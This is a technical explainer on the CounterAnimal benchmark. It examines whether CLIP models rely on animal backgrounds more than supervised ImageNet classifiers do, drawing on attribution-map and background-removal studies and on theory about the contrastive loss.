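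Wang and colleagues suggest that web data contain different spurious cues than ImageNet does, and that CounterAnimal captures the cues found in web data. They also argue, based on a theorem and a fine-tuning experiment, that CLIP's loss offers no extra protection against such cues.

The supervised models also lose accuracy, with drops ranging from 7.65 points for ConvNeXt-L, a large modern network, to 20.31 for AlexNet, a network from 2012. Some of the hard photographs may therefore be difficult for reasons unrelated to CLIP's training data. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that a model relies on the background.

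### Where the two kinds of model overlap

Among larger models, the difference between CLIP and supervised models is much smaller. A CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B drops by 9.39 points, and a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, a larger filtered dataset, drops by 9.42. The three supervised ConvNeXt models drop by 7.65 to 8.30 points. A version of the ViT-H/14 that takes larger images drops by 6.56 points, less than any supervised model in the study.

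Two models with the same encoder can also differ in accuracy. In the table above, most CLIP models are less accurate than their supervised counterparts on the easy photographs too, and weaker models tend to have larger drops. This doesn't hold for very weak models. A CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on a 14-million-image subset of DataComp scored 25.91% on easy photographs and 11.65% on hard ones. Its drop of 14.26 points is smaller than the full-data model's 22.22, but that doesn't make it more robust.

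Wang and colleagues also plotted effective robustness, which adjusts for differences in ordinary accuracy, and reported that their conclusions still held. The table shows a simple version of this comparison, pairing each of five CLIP models with the supervised model closest to it in accuracy on the easy photographs.

| CLIP model | Easy | Hard | Supervised model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
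| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 72.94% | 48.74% | VGG-11 | 73.37% | 56.12% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 73.08% | 56.56% | VGG-11 | 73.37% | 56.12% |
| ResNet-50×64, OpenAI's data | 80.25% | 66.77% | ViT-B/32 | 79.84% | 64.36% |
| ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 85.03% | 70.61% | ViT-B/16 | 84.97% | 74.98% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | ConvNeXt-L | 89.12% | 81.47% |

Seventeen of the CLIP models can be paired with a supervised model that scores within one point of them on the easy photographs. Fifteen of the 17 do worse than their supervised match on the hard photographs, and the average deficit across all 17 is 2.8 points. The supervised advantage on CounterAnimal is therefore fairly consistent, but far smaller than the 7 or 8 points that the drops for the ViT-B encoders suggest.

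### Model size, training data and prompts

The next table shows how the drop varies with the size of the encoder and the training data. It leaves out the ViT-B/32 models because the backgrounds were chosen partly by using that encoder. LAION-400M was also used in that choice, so the results in its column call for some caution.

| Encoder | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | OpenAI's data | DataComp-1B | DFN |
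|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 20.94 | 20.00 | 16.52 | 16.12 | 14.42 |
| ViT-L/14 | 17.59 | 15.96 | 15.10 | 9.39 | 10.22 |
| ViT-H/14 | – | 12.61 | – | – | 9.42 |
| ViT-G/14 | – | 13.49 | – | – | – |
| ViT-bigG/14 | – | 10.61 | – | – | – |

Larger encoders generally have smaller drops. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop roughly halves between the ViT-B/16 and the ViT-bigG/14, although the ViT-G/14 does slightly worse than the smaller ViT-H/14. Among OpenAI's ResNet models, it falls from 23.32 points for the smallest to 13.48 for the largest.

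More data made little difference. LAION-2B is about five times the size of LAION-400M, but training on it made the drop only 0.9 points smaller for the ViT-B/16 and 1.6 points smaller for the ViT-L/14. If polar bears appear with snow throughout the web, a larger web dataset will contain the same correlation.

Filtering the training data seems to help more than using a larger dataset. The accuracy of a ViT-L/14 dropped by 15.96 points when trained on LAION-2B and by 9.39 when trained on the smaller DataComp-1B. Part of this difference reflects better recognition overall, since the DataComp model was also 7 points more accurate on the easy photographs. The datasets differ in their sources as well as their filtering, and each trend is based on only a few models. A later study examined the same factors in 194 models.

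Prompt wording affects the comparison with supervised models more than the paper's summary suggests. Wang and colleagues replaced their single prompt with the average of 80 prompts written by OpenAI. For the CLIP model used to choose the backgrounds, accuracy on the hard photographs rose from 36.95% to 43.22% and accuracy on the easy ones barely changed, so the drop from easy to hard shrank from 30.18 points to 23.46. They concluded that their procedure had overfitted mainly to the prompt rather than to that model.

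They also wrote that their main conclusion was unchanged, because ImageNet models still generally had higher accuracy and smaller drops. That is true of most models with the same encoder. At equal accuracy on the easy photographs, however, the difference nearly disappears:

- A ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp-1B with slightly larger images scored 79.77% on easy photographs and 64.20% on hard ones. The supervised ViT-B/32 scored 79.84% and 64.36%.
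- The ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B scored 85.20% and 74.33%, against 84.97% and 74.98% for the supervised ViT-B/16.
- The ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B scored 91.33% and 85.20%, which is better than any of the supervised models in both groups.

Fourteen CLIP models have a supervised match within one point when they use the 80 prompts, and they trail their matches on the hard photographs by about 0.7 points on average. The average deficit was 2.8 points with the single prompt, though for a slightly different set of matched models. A supervised classifier has no prompt to tune, so comparing the two using one fixed phrase can understate what CLIP's image encoder has learned.

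### Chatbots built on CLIP

Wang and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT4, two open chatbots from 2023 with CLIP-trained image encoders. Because comparing 1,000 possible answers for every photograph would have been slow, they used 20 class names for each animal, the ones the original CLIP model was most likely to confuse.

The researchers asked the chatbots "What is the main object in the image?" and measured how well the language model predicted "A" followed by each class name, so the chatbots did not have to write an answer. Accuracy was much lower when the researchers asked whether a named object was in the image, because the chatbots often said that absent objects were there.

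The paper's main comparison table lists CLIP's 1,000-class results beside the chatbots' 20-class results. The table below uses the correct 20-class figures for CLIP from the appendix.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4 (Vicuna-7B) | 47.99% | 39.73% | 8.26 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40.06% | 30.09% | 9.97 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 82.27% | 64.89% | 17.38 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 86.38% | 72.12% | 14.26 |
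| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 90.13% | 80.46% | 9.67 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 86.57% | 76.88% | 9.69 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt-L | 89.84% | 82.67% | 7.17 |

The correction changes CLIP's scores by only a point or two. Removing the other 980 names hardly helped because most of CLIP's wrong answers were already among the 20 confusable ones.

The chatbots' small drops don't show that they are robust, because they started from much lower accuracy. On the hard photographs, LLaVA lost a quarter of its easy-group accuracy and MiniGPT4 lost 17%, about the same share as OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Both chatbots are long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems.

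### A CLIP model chose the hard backgrounds

Step 4 selects backgrounds on which one CLIP model fails. Other CLIP models are likely to share some of those failures, while an ImageNet classifier may fail on other backgrounds that the dataset leaves out. The dataset can therefore bias a comparison against CLIP, whereas ImageNet-A, which was built from a ResNet-50's mistakes, can bias it against ImageNet classifiers.

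Chance also affects which backgrounds enter the dataset. With about 110 photographs on a background and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is nearly 5 points, so two equally difficult backgrounds can easily differ by the 5 points needed for inclusion. The same photographs are then used to test other models, and if those on one background happen to be distant or blurred, they will be hard for these models too. It would be better to choose the backgrounds using half of the photographs and test models on the other half.

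Wang and colleagues respond that they wanted a test of CLIP's weaknesses and so needed a CLIP model to find them. They also show that these weaknesses are not limited to one model. Across four other CLIP models with different encoders or training data, accuracy was lower on the hard background in 176 of the 180 combinations of model and class. In one exception, a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M recognised beavers more often on grass, the hard background, than in water (85.00% against 75.73%). The team acknowledges that its procedure may have overfitted to the first model for such classes.

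This shows that the hard photographs are hard for CLIP models in general, but it doesn't show whether they allow a fair comparison with supervised models. The final version of the paper addresses this with a second dataset, CounterAnimal-I, which the researchers built by repeating the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of the CLIP model.

| Encoder | Training | Drop on CounterAnimal | Drop on CounterAnimal-I |
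|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, four datasets | 22.22 to 30.18 | 19.60 to 19.84 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 15.48 | 22.85 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, five datasets | 14.42 to 20.94 | 14.64 to 20.49 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 9.99 | 18.42 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, five datasets | 9.39 to 17.59 | 11.21 to 17.11 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 7.65 | 12.67 |

The order reverses for the ViT-B/32, where the supervised model has a larger drop than any of the four CLIP models. The supervised ViT-B/16's drop is within the range for CLIP models with the same encoder. Wang and colleagues say they expected this, because models trained on different data learn different spurious cues. They present CounterAnimal-I as evidence that their procedure can expose the weaknesses of whichever kind of model is used for the selection.

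That defends CounterAnimal as a test of CLIP, but it undermines the claim that supervised models are more robust. Excluding the ResNet-50 used to choose the backgrounds, 16 CLIP models can each be matched with a supervised model that scores within one point of them on the easy photographs in CounterAnimal-I. All 16 outperform their match on the hard photographs, by an average of 6.0 points. On the original dataset, CLIP models were 2.8 points behind. These results don't prove that CLIP is more robust, because the supervised models all trained on the same images as the ResNet-50 and probably share more of its mistakes than the varied CLIP models share with one another.

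The results also raise doubts about how specific CounterAnimal is to CLIP. Across the five ViT-B/16 CLIP models, the average drop was 17.6 points when the backgrounds were selected using a CLIP model and 17.0 when they were selected using the ResNet-50 (CounterAnimal-I). For the five ViT-L/14 models, the drops were 13.7 and 14.0. If CounterAnimal mainly captured cues that only CLIP had learned, these models should have had noticeably smaller drops on CounterAnimal-I. The supervised ViT-B/16's drop, by contrast, nearly doubled on CounterAnimal-I.

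The team says the two procedures picked out very different cues, and lists the backgrounds for nine classes as examples. The easy background is the same in CounterAnimal and CounterAnimal-I for eight of the nine, but the hard background usually differs. For ostriches, the hard background is water in CounterAnimal and rock in CounterAnimal-I, and for crocodiles it is grass in one and trees in the other. For vultures and common iguanas, neither the easy nor the hard background differs. The backgrounds that make an animal easy to recognise seem to be largely the same for both kinds of model, while those that make it hard to recognise vary more.

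### The class names favour ImageNet classifiers

All 45 animals are ImageNet classes. A supervised classifier has trained on roughly 1,300 labelled photographs of each, while CLIP relies on their ImageNet names, some of which are unusual. ImageNet lists the polar bear as "ice bear" and the dipper, a small bird that lives near streams, as "water ouzel".

The CLIP model used to choose the backgrounds recognised only 18.18% of minks and 20.00% of echidnas even in the easy groups, so unusual backgrounds cannot be the main reason it missed these animals. A ViT-L/14 trained on the same data recognised 72.73% of the minks, so the smaller model probably could not reliably distinguish minks from similar animals or match them to the right word. When two names get similar scores, a small change in the picture can reverse their order, so the background will appear to have a larger effect than it would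 on a model that recognises the animal reliably.

Top-five accuracy supports this. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 ranked the correct name first for 85.38% of easy photographs and 70.28% of hard ones, a drop of 15.10 points. The correct name was among its first five answers for 96.12% and 93.19%, a drop of 2.93 points. The model rarely got the general kind of animal wrong. However, any model's drop would shrink as its accuracy neared 100%, and the paper does not give top-five results for the supervised classifiers.

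*From What to How* (2025) measured names and spurious cues separately and reached a different conclusion from CounterAnimal. It searched CLIP models for components that contributed more strongly than expected to confident ImageNet predictions. It found more than 220 failures of four kinds: ambiguous names (a "crane" can be a bird or a machine), compound names such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the image, and spurious visual cues. It then measured how reliably a model scored true images of a class above misleading ones, which included examples of these failures and of 50 spurious cues known from earlier work.

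CLIP resisted spurious cues better than linear classifiers, but was significantly worse with ambiguous class names and with text in the images. Larger CLIP models did better throughout, and more detailed prompts helped, especially against text in the images. The images and cues differed from CounterAnimal's, so the result does not overturn CounterAnimal's figures. It suggests, however, that some of the errors CounterAnimal attributes to backgrounds may come from ambiguous class names.

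## Do backgrounds explain the animal errors?

CounterAnimal's hard photographs may be difficult for reasons other than their backgrounds. Two later studies tried to separate the effect of the background from other causes, one by tracing each wrong answer to a part of the image and the other by removing the backgrounds. Both concluded that backgrounds explain only part of the drop in accuracy. How much they explain is uncertain, because a background can change CLIP's answer in ways that are hard to trace.

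### Tracing an answer to part of an image

*Concept Regions Matter*, by a team from IIIT Hyderabad and Adobe Research, introduced a method called concept cluster importance. It requires no extra training and works as follows:

1. CLIP's image encoder cuts the image into patches and computes a vector for each. A ViT-B/16 produces 196 patches from an image 224 pixels wide.
2. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the patches into seven groups with similar vectors. In a photograph of a bird by a stream, one group might cover the bird and another the water.
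3. The encoder gathers information from the patches through a mechanism called attention. The method blocks attention to one group, so the encoder has to describe the image without it.
4. The similarity between the image and a class name usually falls, from $s$ to $s_k$ when group $k$ is missing. The fall is $\Delta s_k = s - s_k$.
5. After repeating this for every group, the method gives each group the weight $w_k = \Delta s_k / \sum_j \Delta s_j$. Together the weights form a map of the image.

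Suppose the similarity to "water ouzel" is 0.30, and falls to 0.22 without the bird and 0.28 without the water (invented figures). If removing the other groups makes no difference, the bird gets 80% of the weight and the water 20%.

To explain an error, the researchers made the map for the wrong class CLIP chose. A separate model, GroundedSAM, outlined the object and the background. If the map overlapped mainly with the background, they called the error background-driven, and otherwise foreground-driven. They then gave GPT-4o the names of the true and predicted classes and asked whether the two look alike. Confusing classes that look alike, such as mistaking a jaguar for a cheetah, is a fine-grained error, unlike mistaking a polar bear for a bucket.

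The maps identify regions that matter to CLIP. When the researchers replaced pixels with noise, starting with those ranked most important, accuracy on ImageNet fell faster than with any rival method. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.18, against 0.25 for the next best method (lower is better). GroundedSAM's outlines also closely matched an existing set of reference outlines.

### How many errors come from the background

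The team applied the method to a ViT-B/16, apparently OpenAI's. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

| | Easy | Hard | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs misclassified | 32.1% | 46.6% | 14.5 |
| Background-driven share of those errors | 6.23% | 7.26% | 1.0 |
| Background-driven errors, as a share of all photographs | 2.0% | 3.4% | 1.4 |
| Other errors, as a share of all photographs | 30.1% | 43.2% | 13.1 |

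By this count, backgrounds explain about a tenth of the loss. The error rates are 3 to 5 points higher than Wang and colleagues measured for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, but the drop is similar.

The calculation assumes that 6.23% and 7.26% are shares of the errors, not of all photographs. The wording in a shorter 2026 workshop version of *Concept Regions Matter* supports this reading. So does the 60.4% figure for fine-grained errors on CounterAnimal, which is higher than either error rate and so can't be a share of all photographs. The other reading would barely change the conclusion, since it would attribute 1.0 point to the background instead of 1.4.

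Background-driven errors made up a larger share of the total on ordinary ImageNet photographs (9.1%) than on CounterAnimal (6.7%). Fine-grained confusions made up 60.4% of the foreground-driven errors on CounterAnimal and 46.6% on ImageNet. The share is higher on CounterAnimal partly because it contains only animals, many of which have close relatives among ImageNet's classes.

*Concept Regions Matter* suggests that differences in pose may be another cause of the errors. In the CLIP model that Wang and colleagues used to choose the backgrounds, accuracy on flamingos falls from 79.70% in water to 55.45% against the sky. A flamingo photographed against the sky is often flying, so it would look different even if the sky were removed.

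### What the maps can miss

The low count of background-driven errors is less decisive than it looks, because the map explains the score of one class, while CLIP's answer depends on the difference between the scores of two. Suppose a photograph of a jaguar on grassland gives these similarities:

| | "jaguar" | "cheetah" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.292 | 0.295 | Cheetah |
| Grass blocked | 0.290 | 0.285 | Jaguar |
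| Animal blocked | 0.180 | 0.175 | Jaguar |

In an invented example, CLIP labels a jaguar on grass as a cheetah. Blocking the animal lowers the "cheetah" score by 0.120 and blocking the grass lowers it by only 0.010, so the map gives 92% of the weight to the animal. The error therefore counts as foreground-driven and fine-grained, even though CLIP would have recognised the jaguar without the grass. Real scores are also likely to be close when two animals look alike, and those cases make up most of the errors. A more direct test would be to block the background and count how many wrong answers become right.

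The method also misses cases where the background helps CLIP. In the team's example, CLIP identifies a water ouzel from the surrounding water. If the same bird stands on a road, CLIP loses that help and may choose another bird, with a map centred on the animal. The method would not count this as a background-driven error, even though the change of background caused it.

Some background cues may be counted as foreground. The researchers prompted GroundedSAM to include all "foreground objects", so that a distracting bucket would count as foreground. But CounterAnimal's hard background for dung beetles is a human hand, and accuracy falls from 56.92% on earth to 17.02% on a hand. If GroundedSAM outlines the hand as a foreground object, any error the hand causes will count as foreground-driven.

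The published descriptions also differ on step 3. The paper describes blocking attention in every layer of the encoder, while the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* describes blocking it only in the last. By the last layer, the vectors for the animal's patches already contain information about its surroundings, so blocking the background only there would leave that information in place and attribute it to the animal.

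Waterbirds shows that a background can strongly affect accuracy while taking up little of the map. In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025), an ordinary CLIP model recognised 88.5% of landbirds on land but only 34.6% on water. For waterbirds, accuracy was 94.4% on water and 59.0% on land. When the Hyderabad and Adobe team mapped misclassified Waterbirds images, the background received an average attention score of 0.16, compared with 0.04 under an alternative method, TextSpan. The measured reliance on background therefore depends heavily on the mapping method, and even the more sensitive of these two assigns most of the score to the bird.

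### Changing only the background

The team argued that a better test would vary one thing at a time, and built a dataset called COVAR to do this. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including zebras, slugs, airships and dishwashers. An image-editing model, Emu2, placed the object in each photograph on 20 new backgrounds, such as a desert, a living room and a railway track, producing 33,000 images. The team then made 11 more versions of each image, with the object smaller, flipped, rotated, shifted, cropped or seen from another angle, for a total of 396,000.

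Changing the background alone lowered the ViT-B/16's accuracy by an average of 23.78 points, to 52.2%. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

This result casts doubt on the low figure for CounterAnimal. The maps classed only 15.6% of the errors on the new backgrounds as background-driven, or about 7.5% of all the images. Even if none of those errors had occurred on the original photographs, they would explain less than a third of the 23.78-point loss. The object and its pose were supposed to stay the same, so the rest of the loss must come from either editing damage or background effects that the maps miss. If the editing did no damage and the maps miss the same proportion on CounterAnimal, the background would explain about 4 of the 14.5 points there instead of 1.4.

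The editing probably degraded the images somewhat, even though the 41 participants in the team's study gave them an average of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the main object. An edited lizard can look right to a person and still lose the fine texture that distinguishes it from similar lizards. Having Emu2 redraw each object on its original kind of background would show how much the editing itself lowers accuracy.

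The backgrounds are also much stranger than CounterAnimal's. GPT-4o proposed them without reference to any class, and every object appears on all 20, so the dataset includes sharks in living rooms and dishwashers in the ocean. The 23.78-point loss is therefore a poor estimate of how much CLIP would lose on the unusual but real scenes in wildlife photographs.

Still, some of the errors clearly match the background. Across all the objects placed on a railway track, CLIP's most frequent answers were locomotive, bullet train and freight car. COVAR has no bullet trains or freight cars, so those two answers were always wrong. Other scenes provide weaker evidence. "Arabian camel" was the top answer in the desert, for example, but COVAR contains camels, and CLIP would have identified some of them correctly.

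### Smaller objects, new viewpoints and other models

The researchers tested 18 models on COVAR. The table shows nine of them. The number of background-driven errors per 100 images is calculated from the accuracy and the error share. SigLIP 2 is a later model family that resembles CLIP but uses a different loss.

| Model | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors per 100 images | Accuracy, smaller objects | Background-driven share of errors, smaller objects |
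|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3 | 22.1% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5 | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4 | 28.3% | 30.1% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4 | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9 | 32.6% | 30.2% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8 | 30.1% | 35.5% |
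| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8 | 33.5% | 32.7% |
| ViT-H/14 (378 pixels), DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5 | 39.3% | 30.4% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3 | 25.6% | 45.7% |

Accuracy rises by 8.6 points from the smallest to the largest of OpenAI's three models, but the number of background-driven errors per 100 images barely changes. The larger models do better because they make fewer errors of other kinds.

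*Concept Regions Matter* also credits carefully filtered training data with reducing reliance on backgrounds, but the support for this is thin. Among the ViT-L/14 models, training on DataComp-1B gives a slightly lower share than training on LAION-2B, but the DataComp ViT-B/32 has a much higher share than OpenAI's. Encoders with 32-pixel patches also produce coarser maps, which makes their results harder to compare with the others.

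Shrinking the object roughly doubled the share of errors driven by the background for most models. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, it raised background-driven errors from 7.5 to about 25 per 100 images. CLIP may well rely more on the scene when the object takes up less of the image. In one of the team's examples, a shrunken elephant on a railway track is classified as a "freight car".

The size of the increase is less reliable, though. The researchers shrank objects by a factor of up to eight. At a factor of eight, the entire original picture is only 28 pixels wide and covers the area of about three patches. A map made of seven groups of patches can easily fail to isolate something so small, and it will then overlap mainly with the background regardless of which part of the image CLIP is using.

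Changing the viewpoint halved the ViT-B/16's accuracy to 26.1% but left the background-driven share almost unchanged at 16.8%. Turning the images upside down lowered accuracy to 35.2%, again without raising the share. This resembles CounterAnimal, where the error rate rose by nearly half and the background-driven share hardly moved. Unusual angles in CounterAnimal's hard photographs could produce that pattern. The evidence is only suggestive, because the software that made the new viewpoints had to generate sides of the object not shown in the original photograph.

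### Removing the background

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the background more directly. They used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each CounterAnimal photograph. For each object, they replaced everything outside its outline with grey, cropped the picture to the object and enlarged it to full size before CLIP classified it. If the backgrounds caused the whole difference in accuracy between easy and hard photographs, removing them should eliminate it.

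| Model | Drop with backgrounds | Drop without backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 15.0 points | 8.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | about 10 points | about 10 points |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | about 6 points | about 6 points |

The drop remained above 5 points for every CLIP model that Rubinstein and colleagues tested. Removing the background eliminated 43% of the drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, far more than the one-tenth share estimated from the maps for the smaller ViT-B/16. It made almost no difference for the DataComp and DFN models. They conclude that the hard photographs may simply be 8 to 10 points harder.

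They also report that the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs shrank from 17.0 to 15.2 points with AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the animal's outline as an extra input. This is weaker evidence, because AlphaCLIP's input still includes the background. Accuracy rose in both groups, from 79.0% to 84.4% on the easy photographs and from 62.0% to 69.2% on the hard ones. Directing the model towards the animal therefore helped even on the easy photographs, where the background was supposed to help.

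Greying out backgrounds works well where the background is known to matter. On Waterbirds, doing this with the accurate outlines supplied with the dataset raised the ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.7%. The CounterAnimal drop is therefore unlikely to persist only because the method is ineffective.

Each photograph yields several outlines, and the researchers kept the one that gave the highest probability to the true class. Using the correct answer this way is a possible weakness, because it could select a patch of background associated with the class instead of the animal. But in a sample of 100 Waterbirds images, this method picked something other than the bird in only five. Choosing the outline without the correct answer also gave nearly the same result on CounterAnimal, a drop of 8.8 points instead of 8.5.

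Cropping is a more serious problem because it enlarges the animal as well as removing its surroundings. If animals are smaller in the hard photographs, part of the improvement from 15.0 to 8.5 points may come from their new size, and the background would then explain less than 6.5 points. Poor outlines could instead hide some of the benefit of removing the background. For example, a vulture behind branches may lose part of its body when the background turns grey, which would make the hard photographs harder to classify. Testing the same crops with and without their backgrounds would separate the effect of size from that of background.

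Neither study tested supervised classifiers, so neither can show whether such classifiers rely on backgrounds less than CLIP does. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 still lost 8.5 points, close to the roughly 8 points that the supervised ConvNeXt models lose on the unaltered photographs. This similarity could mean that much of the drop in both kinds of model comes from photographs that are hard for any classifier, though these models also differ in size and overall accuracy.

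## Can the contrastive loss prevent reliance on spurious cues?

CLIP's training differs from supervised training in two ways that might protect it against spurious cues. The contrastive loss compares each image with the captions of other images, including images of the same class, and captions can contain details that labels leave out. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) proved that under certain conditions these differences make CLIP more robust than a supervised classifier trained on the same images. Wang and colleagues later proved that CLIP still learns a spurious cue if the cue is strong enough, and concluded that the loss offers no extra protection.

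The two proofs use almost the same mathematical model and don't contradict each other. They differ mainly in the assumed strength of the cue.

### A version of CLIP simple enough to solve

Suppose there are two classes, cows and camels, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. Two numbers describe each photograph, a core feature for the animal and a spurious feature for the background:

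$$z_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y,\ \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad z_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu a,\ \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(m, \sigma^2)$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The variable $a$ is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and it equals $y$ with probability $p$ in the training data and one half in the test data. The strength of the cue is $\mu$. Xue and colleagues fix it at 1, the same strength as the animal, while Wang and colleagues allow larger values. The image and its caption are both noisy transformations of the two features, so a complete caption describes the background as well as the animal.

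Each encoder is a single matrix, $W_I$ for images and $W_T$ for text, and the similarity $s_{ij}$ is the inner product of the vectors for image $i$ and caption $j$. For $n$ pairs, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\big[(s_{ij}-s_{ii})+(s_{ji}-s_{ii})\big]+\frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert W_I^{\top}W_T\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first part falls as matching pairs become more similar and mismatched pairs become less similar. The second part is $\rho/2$ times the sum of the squared entries of $W_I^{\top}W_T$, and it stops the similarities from growing without limit. This "linearised" loss leaves out the exponentials, logarithm and temperature of CLIP's real loss, so it can be solved exactly.

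At the solution, the similarity between an image and a text depends on the covariances between image features and caption features in the training data. A prompt such as "a photo of a cow" has a core feature of $y'$ (1 for cow, −1 for camel) and a spurious feature of 0, because it doesn't mention the background. With $\mu = 1$, its score is proportional to

$$y'\big[(1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2)\,z_{\text{core}} + (2p-1)\,z_{\text{spu}}\big].$$

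The weight on the background, $2p-1$, is zero only if the background is unrelated to the class. So even in the analysis that favours CLIP, the loss gives more weight to the animal but does not remove the background cue.

### Variation within a class

The weight on the animal grows with $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$, the amount by which animals of the same class differ. To match the caption "a brown cow with long horns" to the right photograph, CLIP has to distinguish that cow from other cows, and grass that looks the same in every photograph doesn't help. Xue and colleagues call this mechanism intra-class contrasting. In supervised training, variation has the opposite effect, because a background that hardly varies separates the classes more easily than an animal that varies a lot.

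When $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$, the background is almost constant and $p$ is close to 1, CLIP correctly classifies 69% of images whose background contradicts the class and 93% of those whose background agrees with it. The average, 81%, is close to the 84% that a model ignoring the background would reach. Sagawa and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under similar conditions, a supervised classifier gets at most a third of the contradictory images right, and so at most two thirds overall. The supervised classifier is slightly more accurate than CLIP on images like those in the training data, so better recognition alone doesn't explain CLIP's advantage here.

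The supervised result, however, holds only under strict conditions. At least 2,000 of every 2,001 training images must have the expected background, and there must be at least 100 exceptions, so the training set must contain over 200,000 images. The background's standard deviation can be at most about 0.06. The CLIP result holds for any $p$ above one half, but the proof that CLIP does better applies only when the cue is almost perfectly reliable and almost constant.

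Xue and colleagues also analysed a supervised contrastive loss, which compares images only with images from other classes. In the same model, no linear classifier fitted to the resulting features can do better than about 50% overall. This supports their explanation that the benefit comes from comparisons within a class.

### Details about other classes

In the second mechanism, inter-class feature sharing, CLIP learns about one class from photographs of another. If every photograph labelled "tree" shows green leaves, a supervised classifier may learn to treat green as a defining feature of trees. Photographs of wolves may have bare trees in the background, but the classifier isn't trained to recognise them because the label is only "wolf". If the caption mentions the bare trees, CLIP can learn that trees aren't always green.

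Xue and colleagues model this with $m$ pairs of classes. Each pair has its own core feature, of size 1, and its own cue, of size $\alpha$. Both also appear in images of other classes at a fraction $\beta$ of their usual size, and there they vary independently. Captions always mention the core feature of the image's own class, and mention each other feature with probability $\pi$. CLIP then classifies every test image correctly if $\pi$ is above

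$$\pi_{\min} = \frac{1}{(m-1)\,\beta^2}\left(\alpha^2\cdot\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta} - 1\right),$$

and at most half of them if $\pi$ is below it. At $\pi = 0$ the captions contain no more than labels, and CLIP gains nothing.

In the paper's example of a strong cue, with $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1/3$, the bound limits the supervised classifier's accuracy to about 55%. The threshold for CLIP is $1{,}791/(m-1)$, so even captions that mention everything are enough only if there are more than 3,584 classes. With 10,000 classes, captions need to mention each side feature at least 36% of the time. Web captions cover a huge range of objects, which helps, but many are short titles that leave out most of the picture.

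With a weaker cue, $\alpha = 2$, complete captions for 130 classes are enough. But at that strength the supervised bound no longer rules anything out, so the theory doesn't show that CLIP has an advantage.

### A strong cue

Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 returns to the cows and camels but makes the cue stronger. It requires

$$\mu \geq \frac{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2+2}{2}.$$

With $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$, the background must be at least 1.5 times as strong as the animal. The core feature must also vary more than the background, as in the first model of Xue and colleagues, and $p$ must approach 1. The theorem then gives two lower bounds:

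$$\text{error where } a \neq y \ \geq\ 1-\Phi(\kappa_1)-o(1), \qquad \text{accuracy where } a = y \ \geq\ 1-\Phi(\kappa_2)-o(1),$$

$$\kappa_1 = \frac{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2+2-2\mu p}{D}, \qquad \kappa_2 = \frac{-2\mu p-\sigma_{\text{core}}^2}{D}, \qquad D = \sqrt{(1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2)^2\sigma_{\text{core}}^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}.$$

$\Phi(\kappa)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $\kappa$, and $o(1)$ stands for terms that shrink to zero as the number of training pairs grows. For example, let $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$, $\sigma_{\text{spu}} = 0.5$, $\mu = 2$ and $p = 0.95$:

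1. The product $2\mu p$ is 3.8.
2. The numerators are 1 + 2 − 3.8 = −0.8 for $\kappa_1$ and −3.8 − 1 = −4.8 for $\kappa_2$.
3. The denominator $D$ is √(4 + 2.8² × 0.25), or 2.44.
4. This gives $\kappa_1$ = −0.33 and $\kappa_2$ = −1.97.
5. Without the $o(1)$ terms, the error is at least about 63% where the background contradicts the class, and the accuracy is at least about 97% where it agrees.

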